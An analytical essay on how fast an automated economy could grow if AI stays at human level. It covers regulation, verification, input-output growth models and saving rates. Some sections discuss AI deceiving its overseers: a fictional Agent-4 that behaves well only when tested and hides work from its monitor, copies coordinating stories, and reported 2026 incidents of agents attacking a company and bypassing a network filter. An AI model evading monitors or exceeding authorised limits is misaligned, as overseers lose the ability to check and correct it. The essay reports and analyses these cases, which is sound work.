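Predictable rules also help investors, especially in projects that take years to pay off. Binder estimates that a robot earns back its price in about six weeks, so a buyer could profit even if a ban were likely next year. A power station takes years to build and longer to pay for itself, so its investors need to believe that the government will still allow robot factories when it opens. Fear of a future ban could therefore reduce investment in electricity long before it reduces investment in robots.

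### Targeted rules and blunt ones

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants rules for automated AI research to focus on serious and irreversible harms and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It argues that AI research under such rules could still advance much faster than it does today, and that reducing the risks may be necessary for rapid progress to continue. Such rules are close to what the industrial scenario needs, since factories could use existing AI while a regulator restricts work on the next generation.

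In August 2026 Texas took the much blunter step of pausing grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause may have good reasons, such as protecting other customers' power supply, but it would be a poor way to keep AI at human level while industry expands. It would hold back industry because it applies to a data centre that runs scheduling software for a factory as much as to one that trains a dangerous system. It also might not keep AI at human level, because it leaves existing data centres alone, and a developer that already has enough chips could carry on with its most dangerous work.

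However, blunt rules are easier to check than targeted ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* compares ways for the United States and China to verify an agreement. The simplest is to turn off the AI chips and send inspectors to check that they stay off, but this would also turn off the AI that runs the factories. A more targeted option is to put monitoring hardware on the chips to report what kind of work they do, which could let ordinary use continue. But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the hardware.

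Hidden data centres are a problem under either system, though perhaps a manageable one at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret cluster with 5 percent of the original computing power could do AI research only about 5 percent as fast. Even slow secret research adds up over many years, particularly if the country that is better at smuggling keeps adding chips.

A scenario with targeted rules therefore assumes political goodwill and a way to tell forbidden research from permitted work on the same chips. Without a way to tell them apart, governments have to choose between a limit that some forbidden research gets past and a shutdown that stops the boom.

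### How much checking the boom can afford

When people can't trust a machine's work, somebody has to check it. Suppose this checking must make up 5 percent of all labour hours in the economy, and robots and AI supply the rest. If everyone who works today became a checker, total labour could grow to 20 times its present amount (1 / 0.05). If output grows in proportion to labour, it can also rise at most twentyfold, because nobody would be left to check more robots.

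In other cases, the limit is likewise the share of today's workforce available for checking, divided by the share of all labour that checking requires.

| Share of labour that people must supply | Limit if everyone checks | Limit if a quarter of workers check | Time to reach each limit, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 5 times | 4.3 years and 2.3 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 25 times | 6.6 years and 4.6 years |
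| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 250 times | 10 years and 8 years |

If a quarter of workers could become checkers, growth would hit the limit set by a 5 percent requirement in the third year of a four-year boom. The requirement would hardly affect the boom if everyone could become a checker, but many people would be caring for children, running governments or not qualified to inspect a chip factory.

The limit could change. Better machines could produce more from each hour of labour, and people with good tools could check more work per hour. The required share could also fall as robots build a record of doing a job safely. But checking takes time, and a factory that has to wait for an inspection at every stage would grow slowly even with enough inspectors.

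How much checking is needed depends on why the machines are untrustworthy. Factories handle unreliable equipment by testing a sample of its output, and a small sample is often enough because random defects appear in it at about the same rate as in the whole output. Sampling works badly against a system that behaves well only when it knows someone is watching, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 recognises tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. To catch such a system, people would have to check much more of its work or make tests that it can't distinguish from real tasks.

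AI can do some of the checking too. OpenBrain has the older Agent-3 read every line of code that Agent-4 writes. Agent-3 notices some warning signs, but Agent-4 is much more capable and can hide a great deal from it. Checking would work better with human-level AI, because the checker could be as capable as the system it checks. The checkers would still need to be trustworthy, or at least unable to coordinate with the systems they inspect, so using them reduces the need for alignment but doesn't remove it.

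### Alignment for human-level AI and for superintelligence

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes a sequence of systems that shows the difference between an AI having the right goals and people being able to check them. Safer-1 has bad goals, but it reasons in English that people can read, so they would notice a plot. Safer-2 has the right goals and is still readable. Safer-3 is better than top experts at nearly every intellectual task, and only Safer-2 can follow its reasoning. Safer-4 is superintelligent, and AI systems wrote most of the case for trusting it. If those systems made a mistake, the human researchers could not find out until it was too late.

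Human-level industry needs something like Safer-2, an AI whose actions people can understand, which they can test against experts, and whose designs they can compare with their own. They can also exploit its limitations, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then asks isolated copies the same questions about their past research. The copies can't agree on a story, so they give contradictory answers. This works on Agent-4, which is superhuman at AI research, so it might well work on less capable systems, but it could fail if the copies had settled on their story in advance.

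Making AI readable initially reduces how much it can speed up AI research. In the same ending, Agent-4 could speed it up seventyfold and Safer-1 only twentyfold, though Safer-3 reaches two hundredfold a few months later. The AI Futures Project made these numbers up for the story, but they illustrate a real choice for an industrial scenario between starting with a slower system that people trust and a faster one that needs more checking.

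Aligning one human-level system is also easier than aligning an economy full of them. A fault that appears once in a million working days would be hard to find in testing, but a workforce of 100 million robots would run into it about 100 times a day. Factories could treat these faults as ordinary accidents if they were unrelated, but if every robot ran the same software with the same hidden flaw, many could fail together.

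A scenario that assumes solved alignment for human-level AI shouldn't assume that alignment stays solved when the limit on AI is raised. In Licensed utopia, treaty members review the limit every year and can raise it by a supermajority vote. Each increase allows systems that nobody has run before. An alignment method's success below the old limit is some evidence that it will work above it, but people would have to test it again each time, and the tests become less informative as the systems surpass the testers.

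### The pauses of 2026

Misbehaviour by AI has already delayed real AI projects. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps at Anthropic, which halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

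In September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

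OpenAI's August delays were short. Its large training run restarted on 28 August, and six days later the company began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The September pause had no end date. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no resumption had been reported by 7 October.

These delays were all in developing AI models, and none stopped a factory. They are good evidence that a company will accept some delay when its systems misbehave, but weak evidence about how much misbehaviour would slow industry, since a two-week pause in training makes little difference to a five-year build-out.

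The September pause covered the use of models with tools, so a similar pause would matter much more in an automated economy, where models would use tools all day to operate robots. If one model ran a tenth of the world's factories and its developer found a dangerous flaw in it, the same precaution would stop those factories. Owners could reduce that risk by keeping an older model ready or by using models from several developers, though they would lose some efficiency.

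### Competition between states

Erdil and Besiroglu judge most of the nine objections they review unlikely to be decisive, but they are less sure about regulation. They list the strength of governments' response, but not alignment, among the open questions that keep them from being confident in explosive growth. This fits the four cases, since misaligned AI could still produce rapid growth for a while, whereas a strict enough ban would prevent it.

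A common reply to the regulation objection is that competition between states weakens any attempt to slow growth, because a government that slows its own industry risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to training, doesn't expect countries or companies to stop for long unless others do the same, so it wants a global treaty. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* hears the same argument before it votes. When the two governments later discuss an agreement, their engineers think verification could work, but neither side trusts the other enough to sign.

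Competition can also push governments towards a deal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China is three months behind and offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the American side thinks it is winning and carries on. In the slowdown ending, the two countries' systems are about equally capable, but China still wants both sides to slow down because OpenBrain has five times as much computing power and America could build an insurmountable lead. Mistrust prevents a deal. Plan A depends on a deal between the two countries, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes as verified.

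The reply about competition is stronger against some rules than others. Rivalry makes a capability ceiling harder to keep, because each side fears that the other is secretly exceeding it. It also makes permission to build easier to get, as in *AI 2027*, where both countries waive red tape in their special zones so that the other doesn't build faster. Competition is therefore an equally good reason to doubt both that regulation would stop an industrial boom and that AI would stay at human level during one.

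## Calculating how fast automated industry could reproduce itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind his August essay, Binder uses US industrial statistics to estimate how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself. He assumes full automation but otherwise keeps today's production methods, so the result depends mostly on factory data and very little on guesses about future inventions.

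### Input-output tables

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which list what industries buy from one another. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The process takes years, so the latest detailed set covers 2017.

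Each column of the table lists what an industry uses to make a dollar's worth of output. The column for car-making, for example, gives the cents of steel, glass and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of cars. It leaves out the factory itself, because a car plant doesn't use up its presses the way it uses up steel. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they lose value, typically 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for buildings.

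Everything a sector produces goes to one of five uses:

output = inputs used up + new capital + replacement of worn-out capital + consumption + exports

In symbols, this material balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *K*(d*x*/d*t*) + *Dx* + *c* + *f*

Here *x* is the list of every sector's yearly output, *c* is consumption and *f* is exports. *A*, *K* and *D* are tables with a row and a column for each sector. *A* lists the inputs each sector uses up per dollar of output, so its entry for steel and car-making is the dollars of steel used up per dollar of cars. *K* lists the dollars of each capital good that a sector needs per dollar of yearly output. Multiplying *K* by the increase in output gives the new capital that the increase requires. *D* lists the capital that wears out each year per dollar of output.

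To find the maximum growth rate, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero, so everything beyond running needs becomes new capital. He then looks for a mix of industries in which every sector can grow at the same rate *g*. The equation becomes

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*

where *I* is the table that leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is the output that remains after running needs and wear, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. By a theorem of Perron and Frobenius, only one value of *g* allows every sector a positive output. That value is the maximum growth rate.

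### A two-sector example

A hypothetical economy with two sectors can be solved by hand. One sector makes machines and the other makes materials. Machines are the only capital, and a tenth of them wear out each year.

| Per $1 of yearly output | Machine-making | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines installed | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Machines worn out in a year | $0.10 | $0.20 |

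Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year. The machine-makers use up $40 of materials. The materials sector has to produce $50, because it uses $10 of its own output. Machine-making needs $100 of installed machines and materials production needs another $100, for a total of $200. Each year $20 of these machines wear out. Replacing them leaves $80 of the $100 of new machines to expand the stock, and 80 divided by 200 gives a growth rate of 0.40 a year. The economy doubles in about 1.7 years.

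The automated economy grows this fast only if it produces twice as much machinery as materials, measured in dollars. An economy that started with the capacity to make $100 of each would have $300 of installed machines but could make only $100 of new ones. Of these, $30 would replace worn-out machines, and the remaining $70 would add 23 percent to the stock. The spare capacity for making materials would go unused. Today's shortage of machine tools would therefore slow the start of the boom.

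Longer working hours for machines also raise the growth rate a great deal. If both sectors ran their machines for twice as many hours, they would need only half as many machines for the same output. The stock would be $100, wear would be $10, and the growth rate would be 0.90. The rate more than doubles because the machines in this example wear out with age, regardless of how much they are used.

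### Growth when labour is free

The real calculation covers 398 sectors of the US economy. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power plants to the capital that industry needs, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The appendices contain the equations and data sources. He wrote them with heavy help from AI models and calls them less polished than the main text.

If robots and AI cost nothing, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year with plants running as they do now, so the economy doubles in 1.1 years. The rate rises to 0.77 if plants work at full capacity during their existing shifts, and to 0.85 if they run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. If every plant runs 168 hours a week, the rate reaches 1.38 and the economy doubles in six months. No real plant could do that, because cutting tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool. Binder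 expects the rate for robot factories to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

Like the example, these figures assume that machines wear out with age, not use. If machines wore out in proportion to their output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with round-the-clock running and 9 points lower with no stops at all. Neither correction changes the overall result much.

### The cost of replacing a worker

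Robots and computers take resources to make, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds them as two sectors with their own recipes. The recipe for robots is a blend of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

A robot body in the model costs $30,000. It works all 8,760 hours in a year, and at $30 an hour that is about $260,000 of work, which is how Binder gets his six-week payback. An employee works only about 2,000 hours a year, so one body replaces about four people, or roughly $7,000 of hardware per worker.

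Replacing either office or manual workers also requires computing. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second is plausibly enough to match the human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. It costs $275,000, or about $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Because it runs around the clock, it can do the work of about 130 employees, at $3,300 each. The post gives the payback time as about a week, although its own figure of $70,000 a year per employee implies about two and a half weeks, which is still very short. Altogether, replacing a manual worker takes about $10,000 of capital.

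These costs are much less certain than the factory data. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the post, and Carlsmith's estimate has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Binder therefore ran the model again with robots ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing per worker.

| How hard plants run | Free labour | Central costs | Tenfold costs |
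|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| All 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

With plants running as they do now, the central cost estimates lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. Costs ten times higher cut the rate to 0.33 and lengthen the doubling time to 2.1 years. That fall of two-fifths is significant, although Binder writes in his August essay that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. But a continuous rate of 0.33 still raises output by 39 percent over a year, which is above the threshold for explosive growth.

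The tenfold case covers today's robot prices, but not the full uncertainty about how much computing is needed. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computing as the central estimate, the computing for each worker would cost about $330,000. Such an AI would barely meet the definition of human-level AI, which requires a competitive cost. Commenting on the post as djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially. He doubted this would last long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

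### Why machinery and metals take over

Under central cost estimates, the fastest-growing economy would get more than three-fifths of its output from six sectors that account for about a tenth of output today.

| Sector | Share of output at maximum growth | Share now | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 19.5% | 4.7% | 4.1 |
| Machinery | 17.1% | 1.1% | 16 |
| Primary metals | 6.7% | 0.6% | 11 |
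| Fabricated metals | 6.4% | 1.0% | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 6.4% | 1.1% | 5.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 6.2% | 1.8% | 3.4 |
| Robots | 1.4% | – | – |
| Data centres | 0.5% | – | – |

A sector's share depends on how much the other growing sectors need from it. Almost every industry uses machinery, including the industry that makes it, so they all need more machinery to expand. Machines require metal, and the plants that make machines and metal require buildings. Factories use nothing that hairdressers supply, so hairdressing has no share. The percentages use today's prices, which would change a great deal, and Binder considers the multiples more informative.

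Robots and data centres together make up only about 2 percent of output, so making labour completely free would add little to growth. Most output goes into the heavy equipment and buildings that the robots work with.

### A second route to one year

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimated in 2025 that the number of robots could double in about a year with current physical technology and plenty of AI to control them. They used two calculations, both simple enough to do on paper.

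Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare the value a factory adds in a year with the value of its physical capital. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could in principle pay for a copy of itself in a year. American manufacturing added about 48 cents in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. This ignores the cost of labour, very roughly half of the total, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for it. They think better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Complex factories take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time, and their final estimate is about a year or less.

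The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as an above-average worker, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But that price is for robots from a factory that already exists. If robot makers now spread a factory's cost over ten years of production, but had to build a new factory for each one-year doubling, the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. Building in weeks what now takes a year or two would raise the cost further. Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to one or two years for these reasons, then bring it back to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method.

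The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank him and Constantin Arnscheidt, who worked on the same project, for suggesting the first method, which uses data from the same statistical agency as Binder's. Without any gain in productivity, Davidson and Hadshar's factories also take longer to double than Binder's economy, at two years rather than 1.2. Construction probably explains part of the gap. It needs little capital of its own and makes up a fifth of Binder's fastest-growing economy, but it isn't part of manufacturing.

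Davidson and Hadshar are also less sure of a one-year doubling time than their headline suggests, since their appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". When demand was high, the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years. The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. Single products have therefore grown nearly as fast as the headline estimate, but no whole industrial economy has.

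### Which way the assumptions push the result

Binder's calculation assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms designed to save expensive labour. Robots and computing would cost only about 8 percent of a worker's wage, so firms could spend less on machinery and use more labour. They could also do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. A machine that lasts 30 years would be a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out. Cheaper, less durable machines would let the economy expand faster.

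Old statistics offer some evidence for this. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the free-labour calculation to US tables from 1947 onwards and finds that the maximum growth rate more than halved over that period, as industry replaced workers with machines. Binder then has the model use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017 for each of the 97 sectors he can compare. Each method's inputs come from the same period, so a 1972 aluminium smelter uses 1972 construction firms and 1972 lawyers.

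With all such changes, Binder puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, for a doubling time of four to eight months. Assuming fixed methods therefore almost certainly makes the original result too low, though it is harder to say by how much. Binder is most confident in the step of removing offices and the like, which brings the rate to 0.88 a year with construction delays included. The higher figures depend on guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and whether goods made in 1947 are comparable with those made in 2017.

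Using American data seems to bias the result very little. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. He set aside Ireland, where multinationals' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look wrong. Results for the other 16 range from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with both the average and the United States at 0.54. The largest omission is China, which already makes far more of the goods this economy would need. Binder said in the comments that he could find no reliable data for China but expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour.

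The calculation also assumes a closed economy. That is right for the world as a whole, but it makes the estimated rate too low for a single country, which could import machine tools if it were short of them. The calculation also assumes that every product is made by American methods, including products that the United States mostly imports. If the foreign plants that make those products need more capital, the true rate is lower than the estimate.

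Grouping industries into broad sectors can make the calculated growth rate too low or too high. Averaging different industries together lowers it slightly. With free labour, *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a rate of 0.57 a year using 71 sectors and 0.61 using 398. But a broad sector can also raise the rate by hiding a scarce product within it. The paper has data for 398 sectors on what industries buy from one another, but its data on how much capital they need cover only about 70 industries. In the model, a chip plant therefore needs no more capital per dollar of output than the rest of electronics manufacturing, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories ever built.

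One commenter thought that chip production could well become the main bottleneck, perhaps after a few doublings. djbinder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that firms could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector. The commenter wasn't convinced that money alone could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. The risk of missing a bottleneck is the method's most serious weakness, because an economy that lacks one essential part can't make up for it with more of everything else.

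Leaving out technical progress makes the result too low, and the error grows with time. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect this to happen after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. If it happens after three doublings that each took a year, the fourth would take about six months. They add that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit growth. An engineer commenting on the third post argued that most machines work five times faster if they are five times smaller, and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for an industry of miniature factories. Nobody has built such an industry, and he conceded that ovens and electric motors don't follow the rule.

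### Who would buy the output

Another reader of the first post asked who all this production would be for. Firms make things because someone eventually wants them, the reader argued, so growth should depend on how fast demand grows, and nobody would buy a car every other day. A second reader replied by imagining someone landing on an alien planet with self-copying factories, which could double every month whether or not the local animals wanted anything they made. The questioner objected that people were supposed to stay in control. The second reader answered that people might still want weapons for an arms race, or try to remake the world to suit a religion, and that neither goal has a natural limit. The questioner thought these were special cases and not a normal extension of today's economy.

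At the maximum growth rate, nearly all output goes to factories that are building more factories, so the objection doesn't change that rate. It does affect whether anyone would choose to grow so fast, because investors pay for a machine-tool plant expecting to sell the tools, and the chain of buyers has to end with someone who wants a final product, such as a house or a warship.

There is a lot of unmet demand, though. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so ordinary wants could absorb several years of this growth, and more if people found new things to want. But people would also need money to buy the goods. Another commenter worried that robots would push wages down while the boom pushed up interest rates and the prices of energy and raw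 materials, leaving many people unable to buy the new goods or repay their debts. Whether that happens depends on who owns the machines and how much of the income governments redistribute, which can't be calculated from an input-output table.

Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series for a Forethought podcast, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That criticism is fair, since owners rarely reinvest everything.

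## Estimating how long today's economy takes to convert

Even if owners reinvested everything, the economy couldn't reach its maximum growth rate straight away, because it currently makes the wrong mix of goods. Most American firms supply consumers, and a restaurant can't switch to making machine tools. Machinery production would have to rise 16-fold, or four doublings, even if the economy stayed the same size. Machine makers also need more machines to expand.

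### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to start rising before robots are common. Once AI can do office work, it can direct the people who still do manual work. Workers would carry phones or other sensors that let AI watch the job and advise them in real time. AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This first stage needs no progress in robotics, so it could spread fairly quickly.

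One estimate is that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years through three gains that multiply together. Better advice might double what an average worker produces, since studies of mostly manual jobs find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. And office workers displaced by AI could take manual jobs, which might double the manual workforce.

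The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, because part of a top firm's productivity comes from its good workers and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar concede that AI would improve equipment more slowly than management. Elsewhere in the essay, they call even a sixfold gain "aggressive", given how hard it is to build factories quickly. Some of their readers thought a tenfold gain was too low an estimate, since the best workers in some jobs may be many times better than average.

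Materials are a bigger problem. A plant that makes ten times as many cars needs nearly ten times as much steel and electricity, though better methods can save some. In Binder's model of the conversion, energy output takes five to eight years to grow eightfold, even with full automation from the first day. A doubling or tripling of output from existing plants is much easier to defend than a tenfold rise.

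In the second stage, robots also take over the manual work. A network of factories makes all the parts for more factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. Many early robots may be humanoid, since most existing equipment suits human bodies. The conversion estimates below are for how long it takes to reach this stage.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Smaller things can copy themselves faster, as bacteria do, so Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be the fastest. But nobody today knows how to build such machines, and learning how would take a great deal of experiment. If AI stays near human level, that work would probably take longer than the few years the scenario covers.

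### A formula for the first doubling

The simplest estimate of the conversion time imagines a fully automated sector growing up beside the existing economy. Investors put a share *s* of GDP into it every year. The sector also reinvests everything it produces, so it grows at the maximum rate *g*. If *Y* is today's GDP, which stays constant, and *K* is the automated sector's capital, then

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

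Starting from no capital at all, the solution is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy does. If a dollar of yearly output takes *v* dollars of capital, that happens when *K* = *vY*. *Y* then cancels, and the time to the first doubling is

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)

For the United States, *v* is about 3. Investment in physical capital is about 13 percent of GDP, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit on *s* because the rest of the economy makes things an automated sector couldn't use. With *g* at 0.6, *gv*/*s* is 13.8. Adding 1 gives 14.8, and dividing its natural logarithm, 2.7, by 0.6 gives 4.5 years for the first doubling. With *g* at 0.3, the first doubling takes 6.9 years.

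| Maximum growth rate *g* | 13% of GDP invested | 6.5% invested | 0.1% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 years | 9.0 years | 22.7 years |
| 0.6 | 4.5 years | 5.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 3.2 years | 3.9 years | 8.0 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |

The last two rows cover the range that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for factories redesigned to suit robots. The growth rate matters more than the amount invested. If the investment is halved, the automated sector starts half as big, so it needs about one more doubling, which takes a little over a year when *g* is 0.6. Halving *g* from 0.6 to 0.3 slows every doubling and adds 2.4 years.

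A value of 3 for *v* is too high for the faster rows. A sector that reinvests everything and grows at 0.6 a year must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, so it needs no more than $1.67 of capital per dollar of annual output. The whole economy has a higher ratio because its capital includes houses and offices. With *v* at 1.67, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5.

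A more serious fault is that the formula assumes investors can spend 13 percent of GDP on robots and automated factories from the first day. This makes it too optimistic, because much of today's investment goes into housing and the machinery industry is tiny. A better estimate has to follow each industry separately.

### The conversion sector by sector

Binder modelled the conversion with the 2017 input-output tables, using 71 broad sectors because the full set made the calculation too slow. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to install new equipment. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows, or use more materials than the other sectors supply. Net exports stay at today's level, as does consumption, which means nobody gets poorer.

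The planner's final goal makes little difference. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years should still build machine tools first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip should take the fast road even if it isn't on the direct route.

Sectors grow at such different rates that there is no single date when "the economy" doubles. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer, and utilities, which supply electricity and gas, are the slowest of the sectors that matter for growth. Utilities are already a large part of the economy, which leaves fewer spare resources to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital.

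Binder uses energy output as his main gauge because every other industry needs energy. This choice is cautious, since counting machine tools instead would date the boom to years earlier. The model also assumes that households use no more energy than before, so industry's supply has more than doubled by the time total energy output doubles.

| Energy output compared with today | Free labour, plants run as now | Robots and computing at central costs, plants run as now | Central costs, plants run around the clock |
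|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The cost of robots and computing barely affects these dates. Running plants around the clock brings the first doubling forward by almost two years, because each existing machine can produce more from the start.

Later doublings come faster as the economy approaches the right mix of industries. With plants run as they are now, energy takes 4.3 years to double, then 1.9 years to double again and 1.5 years for the third doubling. The maximum growth rate in this 71-sector version implies a doubling time of 1.3 years, so the conversion is nearly complete after three doublings. Including construction lags would make all these times longer.

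The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and, with round-the-clock running, reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI analysis of humanoid robot parts, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The two estimates roughly agree for the early years, but Binder's later numbers depend on an economy much bigger than today's.

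Assuming a planner who never makes a mistake is generous, because in a market prices have to move the machinery to where it is most useful. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first and idle factories to reopen, and he thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts. Investors might also hesitate for a year or two before they believed in the returns. But the economy will probably have shifted some way towards automation and machinery before AI can do everything, which would shorten the conversion. Binder leaves both effects out because he has no good way to estimate them.

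### Why scrapping old capital helps little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Much of it is in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing machine economy would hardly need. To test whether stripping these assets for parts would speed up the conversion, Binder let the planner demolish any sector's capital and reuse a fraction of the components.

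Even when the planner could reuse an unrealistically high fraction of existing capital, energy output doubled only a few months sooner. Most of that capital supplies things that people still want, so the planner can't remove it without lowering living standards. A warehouse might make a decent robot plant, but houses and shops contain little that a factory can use.

Asking people to put off buying cars and refrigerators frees even less, because durable goods are under 2 percent of consumption in Binder's data.

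### How much people save

If consumption is frozen, the share of output going into investment passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. No country would keep living standards flat that long while its output multiplied. How much of the extra output people would consume depends on their preferences, which can't be inferred from factory data.

Economists often approach this with a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who studied in the 1920s how much a nation should save. It balances the gain from reinvesting against two reasons to consume now. People may care less about the future or fear that it won't come, and an extra dollar means less to them once they are rich. The best growth rate is then

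(*g* − ρ) / η

Here *g* is the maximum growth rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

If *g* is 0.59, ρ is 0.10 because people fear a catastrophe, and η is 1.5, the economy should grow at about 0.33 a year and double in just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives almost the same result, with growth falling from 0.59 to 0.32.

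Under the rule, people should save a fraction 1/η of output when ρ is small. Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average answer was 1.35, which implies saving about three-quarters of output, and the most common answer was 1, which implies saving nearly everything. These shares are hard to believe, because even China, which has had the highest saving rate of any large economy in recent decades, has saved at most about half of its income.

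Binder doesn't trust the rule for the conversion years either. He instead gave the planner a fixed limit on the share of GDP that could go into investment, while still keeping every kind of consumption at or above today's level. With plants running around the clock, the results were:

| Share of GDP invested | Energy output doubles | Energy output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 3.8–3.9 years |
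| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 20% | under 6 years | – |

Raising the saving rate above about 70 percent doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as their equipment allows. Saving matters more later, when those industries are large. A country that invests 30 percent takes only 1.2 years longer to double its energy output than one that invests 50 percent, but 2.1 years longer to quadruple it.

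Consumption can't rise much at the beginning because several industries already sell all their spare output to consumers and can't supply more until they have more capacity. When Binder modeled steady growth in consumption, he had to delay the start of that growth by a year. Even when consumption grew fast after that, energy output doubled in about 3.2 years, compared with 2.4 years if consumption never rose.

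Within a few years, people in an economy that invests 60 to 80 percent of its output consume more than people in a low-saving one, because their economy is so much bigger. But an economy can also grow very fast while consuming a lot. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months once it has the right mix of industries, and so would the amount it supplies to people.

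Competition between countries could raise saving. If two countries start out equal with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 per year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the output of the second after two years. That gap matters a great deal to governments that fear a rival's army, but less to two friendly democracies, where voters might prefer a much higher standard of living now to a larger stock of machine tools in two years.

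### War production in the United States

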